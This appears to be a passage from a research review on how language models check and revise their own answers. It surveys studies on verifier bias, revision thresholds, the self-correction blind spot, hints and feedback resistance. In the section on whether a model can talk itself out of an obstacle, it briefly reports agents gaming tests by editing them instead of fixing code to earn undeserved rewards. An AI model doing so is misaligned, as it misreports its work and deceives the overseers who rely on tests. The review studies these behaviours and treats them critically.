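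*S²R* (2025) reports that models tend to verify an answer by solving the problem again, even when the prompt tells them not to. On 500 mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B caught 67% of its wrong first answers by re-solving the problem and 78% by checking the answer some other way. But the other checks also led it to reject 23% of its right answers, compared with 13% for re-solving.

A lenient checker would also accept many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates leniency from a bias toward one's own errors, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had produced them. Even after the analysis accounted for some checkers being more lenient and some models' errors being easier to accept, checkers were consistently more likely to accept wrong answers they had produced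 themselves.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much accuracy improves when a solver keeps trying until a checker accepts an answer. With enough tries, the final accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are right, so the gain is that share minus the solver's original accuracy. In the worked example, the self-check accepts 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones, a gain of 7 points, while the outside test accepts 80 right and 2 wrong, a gain of nearly 18. Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked themselves and the largest when the checker came from a different model family. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers when checking their own work or that of models in the same family.

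They suggest another reason for the small gains, which is that a model that has already checked its work gets little from checking again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The worked example fits this explanation, since 10 of the 12 errors left after the first check are misconceptions and the second check therefore catches only about 13% of those 12. A model that habitually rechecks would then look like a poor judge of its own finished answers, even if its earlier checks had helped.

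Training can also shrink the overlap between a model's errors and its blind spots. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training in checking made even small models much better at judging their own solutions. Training only on producing solutions improved their checking only slightly and sometimes made it worse. Practice at checking seems to turn some misconceptions into errors the model can catch, though the training presumably relied on answers that someone else had verified.

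An independent test can show that a program is wrong without giving the model the idea it needs to fix it. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* examined three models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as they repaired their own programs in response to feedback, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

### When does revising an answer help?

The worked example assumed that a recheck never spoils a right answer. In practice it sometimes does, and for an accurate model even a low rate of spoiling matters. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $c$ the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer, and $i$ the chance that it introduces an error into a right one. After a revision, accuracy is

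$$a' = a(1-i)+(1-a)c.$$

This exceeds $a$ when $(1-a)c > a\,i$, or

$$\frac{c}{i}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, propose this as a test of whether to revise. A more accurate model has more right answers to ruin and fewer wrong ones to fix. The last column below assumes that a revision corrects 10% of wrong answers.

| Accuracy before revision | Corrections needed per error introduced (as rates) | Highest tolerable error-introduction rate |
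|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 80% | 4 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 1.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.1% |

Liu and Meng tested models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of everyday reasoning. Repeated revision improved o3-mini by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, left o4-mini unchanged, and made the other models worse, including GPT-5. The models that avoided losses introduced errors into fewer than 0.5% of right answers. GPT-4o-mini did so at a rate of 2%, which applies again in every round, and lost 6.2 points. Instructing it to verify before changing anything cut the rate to zero and turned the loss into a gain of 0.2 points.

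Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, follow the same equation over many rounds. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy approaches a ceiling of

$$\frac{c}{c+i},$$

wherever it started. With $c=10\%$ and $i=2\%$ the ceiling is 83.3%. A model that starts at 70% climbs to 71.6% after one round, while one that starts at 90% drops to 89.2%. Liu and Meng's condition is the same as asking whether the model is still below its ceiling.

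Yang and colleagues found that the formula closely fitted five rounds of revision across eight models and eight datasets. But the model saw only its latest answer in each round, whereas in a reasoning chain it can see everything it has written. The formula also makes the strong assumption that rates are constant. In the example with slips and misconceptions, the first check corrects 40% of the errors, the second 13% and the third 3%, because the easy errors are corrected first.

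Outside feedback can change both rates. Yang and colleagues show that if a perfect verifier protects every right answer, $i$ is zero and accuracy converges to 100%, as long as the model has some chance of correcting each wrong answer. Without such a verifier, a model has difficulty knowing when to stop. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models could not reliably recognize their correct answers, and over several rounds they broke more answers than they fixed. A passing test helps an agent partly by giving it a reason to leave the code alone. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly concludes that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available.

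### Reversibility, cost and delay

An action is reversible if later actions can return the environment to its earlier state. A reasoning chain's text only grows, so strictly it never returns to an earlier state, but the model can go back to any earlier line and continue from there because the problem in the prompt does not change. The abandoned text stays in the context and may still influence the model, as Guo and colleagues' experiment with Qwen suggested, but nothing outside the text needs repair.

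An agent may have to undo what it did before it can try again. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognized the problem at step 5 but did not reopen Delta's site to resume the search until step 8. The study therefore records recognition and recovery separately. In a reasoning chain they usually come close together, because the model can often fix an error just by writing the right number.

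The flight search was at least recoverable. Reading a file usually leaves nothing to undo. An agent can restore a file from a backup or cancel a booking, though it may have to pay a fee for the cancellation, but it can't make a recipient unread an email. When an action could do lasting damage, the agent should check before acting, because a later check may come too late. Even training environments offer only limited practice with this. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, a blog post that covers much the same ground as Lin's essay, recommends environments that reset quickly, so the worst mistake ruins only one attempt, although a deleted file may stay deleted until that attempt ends.

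The two kinds of obstacle differ less sharply in the time and money needed to find them, and in how long after a mistake they appear. The post gives the example of a test suite that takes 5 to 30 seconds to run, during which a model that writes 50 tokens a second could produce 250 to 1,500 tokens of reasoning. Because rechecking takes comparatively little time, a model can recheck almost everything, whereas an agent has to decide which uncertainties to test. But long chains also cost money, and an early slip can surface as a contradiction thousands of tokens later, much as a bad edit can surface in a test run the next day.

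### Can a model talk itself out of an obstacle?

A model that has written "wait, that looks wrong" can write "no, it's fine" in the next line and carry on. It can also dismiss a failed test as faulty, but the test will usually fail again on the next run, because misreading or ignoring the obstacle doesn't remove it. A model with permission to edit the tests, however, can remove the obstacle. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* lists changing the test instead of the code among the ways agents earn undeserved rewards, so how independent an observation is depends on what the agent has access to change.

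A model can also persuade itself by accident. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain how in *Shaking the foundations*, using a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns to imitate the expert from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In those records, the opened box always contains the prize, whether it is box 1 or box 2.

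Now the model plays. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability one half. If it treats its own choice the way it treated the expert's, it applies Bayes' rule to the prize's location $\theta$ given the choice $a$:

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1.$$

The model is now certain it will find the prize, but it will find it only half the time. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the expert knew the location, but the model's choice is no more informative than a coin toss. The location is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both the expert's choice and the result.

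The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Someone who sees that a sprinkler has been running learns something about the season, but someone who turns it on does not. Likewise, in the box game, $P(\theta=1\mid \text{do}(a=1))$ stays at one half, and so does the predicted chance of a prize.

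Opening the box ends the delusion in this game, but an observation is not always enough to do so. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model pulls machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own pull as evidence of what the expert would choose, the pull counts 6 to 1 in favor of machine 3 over any rival, while the loss counts only 3 to 1 against. The combined odds are 2 to 1 in favor, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In one such run, it pulled machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. The model settled on the best machine in only one of the three printed runs in which it treated its pulls as evidence, compared with all three in which it treated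 them as interventions.

Language models can similarly mistake their own guesses for evidence. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that is unsure who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so the model may treat the name it wrote as evidence and repeat it with growing confidence. An agent that writes "the server is up" in its reasoning without any evidence risks the same mistake.

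If there is no hidden confounder, so that the model can see everything the expert could see, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction and the problem vanishes. It becomes small if the observations reveal most of what was hidden. A model with limited computation can still be misled on a complete mathematics problem, even though the author had no secret facts about it, because the right answer is in practice hidden from a model that can't easily redo the calculation. A textbook writer has normally checked a line such as "30 − 25 + 3 = 8", so the line is good evidence in a textbook but weaker evidence in a chain the model has just written.

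Training a model on its own attempts can also correct the delusion. Douglas and colleagues built a padlock game with 15 switches, in which the code for the last five changed every time and only the expert knew it. After copying the expert, a small model was far too confident that its own attempts would open the lock. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures marked as such, cut a measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no access to the code.

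Outcome reinforcement learning on mathematics also grades a model's own attempts, so it may well reduce this kind of overconfidence about calculations. It gives the model no such training about servers or paper authors, because nothing in a closed problem depends on them.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

The best argument that the two kinds of obstacle differ only in degree starts with mathematics, which also offers resistance. A model can't choose whether a proof contains a contradiction, and no rewording makes 7 × 4 equal 32. Zenil and colleagues argue that AI systems that improve themselves need some way to discover that they are wrong, and they count proof checkers and formal contradictions as ways to do this, alongside observation and experiment.

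They are right that mathematics provides a standard the model can't alter, but that standard doesn't automatically correct a particular chain. In the number puzzle, the model wrote 7 for 30 − 25 + 3, which is 8, and nothing stopped it from continuing. A contradiction stops a chain only if the same model that made the mistake derives the contradiction, notices it and accepts it. A missing file, by contrast, stops a program even if the agent is sure the file exists. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can stop a false proof just as firmly, but its report comes from outside the chain.

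*ArCHer* (2024) also supports the formal case for treating reasoning and interaction as one learning problem. It shows that a conversation or task with several turns can be described equivalently one token at a time, with any way of producing text earning the same expected reward in both descriptions. The environment is still present in the token-level description, because the next state at the end of each turn depends on a response that the model did not choose. The equivalence shows that the same methods can train both skills, but not that practice at one teaches the other.

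Even in single-turn training, the final reward comes from a grader that is outside the model and does not share its misconceptions. In the worked example, self-checks could never reduce errors below 10%, but training can if some attempts happen to avoid the misremembered formula. However, the grader's right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit and reaches the model only between attempts. The model can learn to check before answering, but it never has to respond to a report that its answer was wrong.

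The distinction between obstacles a model finds by itself and those the world reports is least clear for a code interpreter. A model can call one in the middle of a reasoning chain, read the result and continue. If it asks for 30 − 25 + 3, the answer of 8 adds no fact about the world, since the puzzle already implied it, but the interpreter does not share the model's tendency to write 7. As in other intermediate cases, some differences between the two kinds of obstacle are present without the others.

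| What exposes the obstacle | New facts about the world | Independence from the model's mistake | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recheck in the chain | None | Partial | None outside the text |
| Arithmetic in a code interpreter | None | High, if the model entered the right expression | Usually none |
| Tests on a copy of a codebase | Facts about the code | High, unless the model wrote the tests | Reversible if there is a backup |
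| A request to a live service | Facts about the service | High, unless the model misread the reply | Sometimes irreversible |

The rows of this table differ by degree in independence, cost and delay, and better training in checking can narrow some of those gaps. But extra reasoning can't raise the ceiling on facts about the world, and a closed chain has no lasting effects. A model that practices with an interpreter can learn to trust a result over its own arithmetic and still have no experience of a file that another program changed while the model was thinking, or of a message it can't take back.

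## Does it matter whether the error or the hint comes from the model or from outside?

Early experiments on self-correction only asked a model to look at its answer again. Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way without feedback based on the right answers. Kamoi and colleagues added in their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, that studies often overstated self-correction because they used unfair comparisons or impractical set-ups. Studies from 2026 find that the result depends heavily on the task and the model. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to revise their answers. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on inferring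 causes from correlations. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because most of its first answers were wrong. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that revision brought large and consistent gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. It removed about two-thirds of the errors on these puzzles, averaged over five models.

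In these tests the model works alone, so they don't compare sources. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) does compare them, by having models revise the same flawed responses with and without a user's comment. On naturalistic examples, the comment raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But the comment adds two things at once, input from outside and information about what is wrong.

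### The same mistake with a different author

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) kept the mistake the same and changed only who appeared to have made it. In one version, Tsui wrote a mistake into the model's own reply, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, and let the model continue. In the other, Tsui put the same mistake in the user's message and let the model reply. In the paper's example, the model ends its turn without comment when the mistake is in its own reply. When the mistake is the user's, the model explains that the answer is 2 and suggests trying a calculator or counting blocks.

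Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

$$B = 1-\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{mistake in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{mistake in the user's message})}.$$

$B$ is 0 when it makes no difference who appears to have made the mistake, and 1 when the model never recovers from a mistake in its own reply. On school word problems, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the mistake was the user's and 65.5% when it was in the model's own reply, so $B$ is about 0.33. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, $B$ averaged 0.645.

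The table gives those models' average accuracy on the three sets of mistakes.

| Mistakes | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slips on trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Planted errors in school word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Genuine errors from model-written solutions to harder problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

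Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. Evidently the models could correct most of these mistakes but didn't do so unprompted. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every item in the three sets contains a mistake, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model change a right answer.

The experiment varies who makes the mistake, but not who reports it. Nothing in the user's message points out the mistake, so the model has to report it in both versions. When the mistake is in the model's own reply, the task is the same as rechecking a step in its reasoning chain. A mistake in the user's message is more like the quiet faults in Kraishan's experiment, where a tool returned a plausible but wrong result.

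Tsui had inserted the mistakes in the model's reply, so they weren't the model's own either. Tsui also tested three small models on mistakes they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these mistakes were presented as a user's work, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. This is a hard test because each model had already missed these mistakes once. Many of them are probably misconceptions, whereas changing the apparent author helps with mistakes that a model could recognise but doesn't look for.

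### Why reasoning models mostly lack the blind spot

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use for fine-tuning. People tend to write and prefer polished answers, which show no mistakes and so no corrections. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none of the words Tsui counted as signs of correction, such as "wait" and "hmm". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

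To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces rich in corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces came from subjects other than mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, so the habit carried over between subjects. Part of the reduction in the blind spot came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's mistakes. On the word problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the mistake was in the model's reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the mistake was the user's.

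Models with reasoning training have only a small blind spot for their own mistakes, and some correct them slightly more often than a user's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 91.6% of the word problems when the mistake was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. Outcome reinforcement learning may explain this, since it can reward a model for overruling text in its own turn, which training on polished examples never requires. But the direct evidence comes from Tsui's fine-tuned Llama and the distilled DeepSeek models, which learned by imitating traces that contain corrections, and none of the comparisons separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other training.

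A model can learn to correct itself in a reasoning chain and still fail to do so when it answers directly. The Qwen3 models' training included GRPO, and the same weights can run in thinking mode, which writes a reasoning chain first, or in non-thinking mode, which doesn't. When the mistakes were in its own reply, Qwen3-14B averaged 84.3% accuracy in thinking mode and 11.7% in non-thinking mode. Adding "Wait" in non-thinking mode raised accuracy to 86.8%. Presumably an agent that acts without reasoning first could have the same problem.

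Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, recording each model's activations at the end of a mistake and taking the average difference between when the mistake was in the model's own reply and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed a mistake in its own reply raised its accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to as much as 25.8% at moderate strength. A random change of the same size had no effect. This suggests that the model represents whose turn it is and corrects mistakes less often in its own. "Wait" hardly moves the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

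Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause instead. Let $h_t$ be the model's internal state at step $t$. Over $T$ steps, a small disturbance to that state is multiplied by

$$F_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}.$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether a disturbance grows or fades when it is repeatedly multiplied by $F_T$. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot exists exactly when $\rho\ge 1$, because the model's own errors then grow until the model processes them as normal. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when $\kappa$, its relative effect on the internal state, exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$.

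This theory has serious problems. The proof treats a mistake by the model as a disturbance to its internal state and a mistake by the user as ordinary input text, but Tsui inserted both kinds as text. The proof about "Wait" derives $\kappa<(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, the reverse of the condition it is meant to establish. Petrova and Vejsiu explain the effect of "Wait" using $\rho=0.95$, but their own theorem predicts no blind spot at that value. They report larger blind spots in models with higher estimates of $\rho$, but the text models with high estimates had learned from examples and those with low estimates from reinforcement learning, so the difference in training would explain the pattern equally well. Tsui's account has better support, because changing the training data changed the blind spot.

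### When does a hint do more than a recheck?

Tsui kept the content fixed and changed its apparent author. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead changed what came next at a given point in a model's reasoning chain and measured the effect on the model's chances of success.

Because models write "wait" more often when they are in trouble, Lee and colleagues compared continuations from the same point. Let $s$ be the problem plus the chain up to that point. The value of $s$ is the share of $N$ sampled continuations that reach the right answer $y^*$:

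$$V(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[a^{(n)}=y^*\big].$$

Suppose the model's next word is "wait". The researchers sampled eight continuations that kept the word and eight from which they banned it, along with eight other expressions of doubt or checking, such as "hmm", "maybe" and "alternatively". The effect of the expression is

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{kept}}(s)-V_{\text{banned}}(s).$$

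If five of eight continuations succeed with "wait" and three of eight succeed under the ban, the effect is 5/8 − 3/8, or 25 percentage points. Both groups start from the same difficulty, so it can't account for the difference. But the ban lasts for the whole continuation and covers everyday words such as "might" and "seems", so the effect includes more than the value of one recheck. It measures the value of being free to use any of the banned words from that point on.

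The study used five Qwen3 models and three Gemma 4 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. It kept only problems that a model solved in between a quarter and three quarters of its 16 attempts. Testing 13,400 expressions of doubt took about 215,000 continuations, and the tests with added hints brought the total to 272,000.

Small models often expressed doubt but gained little from it, and the benefit grew substantially with model size. Self-doubt helped mostly at points from which some continuations already succeeded, where it made the right answer more common and the final answers less varied. Lee and colleagues call such a point an execution bottleneck, meaning that the model can reach the solution but doesn't do so reliably. If none of the eight continuations succeeds, they call it a knowledge bottleneck. *More Yap Less Meaning*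 found that small models' accuracy fell as their self-correction got longer, though harder problems may also lead to longer corrections.

For the hints, the researchers cut failed chains at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length and added one of three things before letting the model continue:

- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, is that correct?"
- a relevant hint, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote after solving the problem, with instructions not to reveal the answer
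- a hint for an unrelated problem.

At knowledge bottlenecks, the unrelated hints did little, the prompts to reconsider helped modestly, and the relevant hints helped far more. The unrelated hints also add text and interrupt the chain, so the advantage of a relevant hint must come from its content. The researchers had selected points where all eight continuations failed, so a few fresh continuations could be expected to succeed whatever was inserted. The unrelated hints control for this too.

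"Out of reach" is too strong a description of these points. A chain with a 5% chance of success still fails eight times in a row about 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues drew 64 continuations from each of 76 points where the first eight had failed, and 28 of those points had at least one success. At those 28 points, relevant hints still helped much more than prompts to reconsider. Rechecking seems to make a reachable solution more reliable but rarely makes a very unlikely solution likely.

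In science, hints mainly supplied missing knowledge, which was a more common bottleneck there than in mathematics. In mathematics, they described a strategy or a direction for the derivation. The mathematics hints add usable information, in Xu and colleagues' sense, but no new facts. Hints appeared inside the model's own chain, with nothing to mark them as coming from outside. Whether the model could have written a line unaided matters more here than where the line appears to come from.

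The prompts to reconsider test the model's rechecking of its work within the reasoning chain. The relevant hints are closest to a failing test, because they are outside help with an error the model made itself. But a failing test usually reveals a problem and leaves the model to fix it, whereas these hints pointed towards the fix. Neither the prompts nor the hints were obstacles from the environment.

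Larger models also made better use of the hints, so using outside information seems to be a skill that small models partly lack. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in this skill. The resulting model, FlyBy-4B, reasons first and can then send a short question to a stronger model, which doesn't see the original problem. When FlyBy-4B chose to ask, asking raised its chance of success by 5.3 percentage points on average, while more thinking added essentially nothing. A small model can therefore learn to tell when rechecking has stopped helping.

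On 1,158 hard problems, the estimated chance of at least one success in eight attempts was 21.2% for Qwen3-4B and 46.0% for FlyBy-4B. Another version, which received extra reinforcement learning on closed problems and couldn't ask for help, reached 21.6%. Further practice without outside help achieved little here, but the comparison with FlyBy is uneven because much of FlyBy's gain comes from the stronger models' knowledge.

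### Correct feedback that doesn't lead to a correct answer

Outside information helps only if the model can act on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models near-ideal feedback on their mistakes. Like a failing test, this feedback came from outside and concerned the model's own error. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the right answer, and with a full solution if there was one, then explained the mistake. Software masked the final answer in the explanation. The tested model could try again up to ten times.

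Detailed feedback worked much better than telling the model only that its answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points more than without them. But progress slowed sharply after two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached had it used all the correct feedback. On AIME, even the best models remained 15% to 25% short of that level.

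Jiang and colleagues then had o4-mini read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at the problems it never got right. Depending on the benchmark, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to how Claude handled the feedback, and most of the others to poor feedback. The 100% figure is from AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it covers few failures. Extended thinking improved Claude's first answers on several benchmarks but hardly changed the share of failures attributed to its handling of feedback on most of them.

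The researchers call this "feedback resistance", but some of it may be inability. In one task, models had to multiply ordinary five-digit numbers using the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, and none exceeded 20% after ten rounds. A model can accept correct advice about such a calculation and still miscalculate. Inability explains the multiple-choice results less well, because models often kept returning to one or two options after learning that they were wrong, and trying another letter takes no mathematical skill.

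The models' initial confidence didn't predict how much they improved, which counts against overconfidence as the explanation for their resistance to feedback. Familiarity with the topic and the number of reasoning steps didn't explain it either. The researchers also tried drawing 25 new answers at a higher level of randomness and discarding any that repeated an earlier mistake, which raised accuracy but still left it below the target. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well use feedback better.

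### Bad text inside the chain

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when bad text is in the chain and nothing outside points it out. The researchers mainly tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted text at the start of each chain, either empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question or a wrong solution to the right question. The chain for a problem about a polynomial might start with "Okay, so I have this question about photosynthesis."

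The large models recognised the unrelated solutions almost perfectly when shown them separately and asked whether they addressed the question. When the same text appeared in their own chains, they often continued from it, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 92% of its original level. The comparison is a little unfair, because the separate question specifies what to check, while in the chain the model has to start that check unprompted.

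Yang and colleagues read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model that began with a short piece of unrelated reasoning. In 28 of them, the model continued in the style of the inserted text. In 29 of the 30, it rechecked something at least once, but only within the line of reasoning it was already following. This kind of checking can miss that the reasoning addresses a different question from the one asked.

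Larger models did no better with these short unrelated openings, and the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. A general instruction to spot and correct mistakes hardly changed the results. Adding "But wait, let me think again" directly after the bad text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and for full-length solutions to altered questions, but the models still reached no more than about half their normal accuracy.

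These results don't necessarily conflict with Tsui's finding that distilled DeepSeek models had little blind spot. Having no blind spot means only that a model corrects mistakes in its own reply about as often as those in a user's, which may not be very often. The inserted text was also more disruptive. In *BODHI*, Saha and colleagues put a stray step after the start of a correct solution, so the model had sound work to return to, whereas a model whose chain opens with photosynthesis can return only to the original question. Both experiments belong with the recheck in the chain, although researchers wrote the bad text.

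Earlier mistakes can also do harm when a model doesn't need to fix them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word and the model added that word's number to a running total. If each step succeeded independently with probability 0.99, the chance of completing $t$ steps without a mistake would be $0.99^t$, which drops below one half at step 69. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of a flawless run fell below one half within 15 turns.

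To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. They scored each new answer by whether the model had added the latest number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the last total on record is 40 and the next word is worth 7, then 47 counts as right whatever the true sum. This kept earlier mistakes from making later answers wrong just by being carried forward in the sum. Even so, the more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They explain that a language model learns to continue a text in the way that fits it best, so it is more likely to make mistakes when the text already contains many.

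Larger models handled long histories better but were no better with histories that contained errors, and even models with more than 200 billion parameters did worse after them. This setup, too, is closest to a model rechecking its own reasoning chain, because the errors seem to be the model's own and the user supplies new words but never comments on the totals. The task measures how far mistakes spread and gives no credit for repairing them.

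Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 thinking models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking non-thinking models to reason step by step did not remove it, and asking them to verify their answers did not fully remove it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train the thinking models to produce the correct result instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that these models may benefit because the software deletes their old reasoning after each turn, so they start the next turn without it.

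The second explanation has some support. The thinking models' chains didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and removing earlier turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking. In Guo and colleagues' rebus experiment, Qwen 3.7 Plus also gave up a wrong answer more readily once a summary had replaced its earlier reasoning. But forgetting works well in the adding task because each turn needs only the last total and the next number. An agent repairing a program may need to remember which fixes it has tried, so it can't always protect itself from old mistakes by deleting them.

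## Do recovery habits learned in reasoning carry over to tasks with outside feedback?

Recovery habits can carry over to interactive tasks in two ways. A model trained only on closed problems might use them the first time an environment returns an error, or it might do badly at first but need less interactive training than another model to become competent. Let $S_m(n)$ be the success rate on an interactive task for a model with training history $m$ after it has learned from $n$ demonstrations of the task. Immediate transfer means a higher $S_m(0)$, and easier learning means reaching a given success rate with a smaller $n$. Neither guarantees the other, just as knowing Spanish helps a person learn Romanian but doesn't let them follow a conversation in it.

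Success rates are an imperfect measure of recovery. A model that makes fewer mistakes will finish more tasks even if it recovers from mistakes no better than before, so the most useful experiments test what a model does after something goes wrong.

### Being told to try again

The simplest outside feedback is a message that an answer is wrong, like a failing test without the error message. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics with one answer per problem. They then gave it up to five turns at each new problem and told it to try again after every wrong answer. In nearly 70% of the cases where all five answers were wrong, the model gave the same answer five times.

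One of their examples assigns numbers to letters in a repeating pattern and asks for a missing value, $X$. Before reinforcement learning, the model guessed a value, learned that it was wrong, worked out that the pattern repeats every eight letters and changed its guess. After single-turn training, a model given the same kind of problem misread the pattern, derived $X-3=-1$ and repeated that derivation in the next four turns. Neither found the right value, but the model before reinforcement learning did change its rejected answer, which is a necessary step in correcting it.

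The 70% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it excludes cases in which the model corrected its answer. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong first answers, corrects 30 in later turns and never changes 49 of the other 70. It then repeats itself in 70% of failed cases but in only 49% of all cases that began with a wrong answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. In every model, the share of answers that did not repeat one from an earlier turn fell after training. The table gives one example for each training method. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are modified versions of GRPO, which is itself derived from PPO.

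| Method | Model size (parameters) | New answers before training | New answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |

The models differ in size and starting point, so these figures can't rank the methods.

The researchers explain the repetition with a short piece of probability theory. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the chance that a model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$. The chance that two independent answers are the same is the collision probability,

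$$\text{Coll}(q)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-H(q)},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will match itself with probability $0.81+0.01$, or 82%, and the bound guarantees at least 72%. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, the same loss of variety that Saha and colleagues measured in *BODHI*. Entropy then falls and the guaranteed rate of repetition rises. If all the failed problems were alike, a model would have to put about 93% of its probability on one wrong answer to repeat it five times in 70% of cases, since $0.93^5\approx 0.70$.

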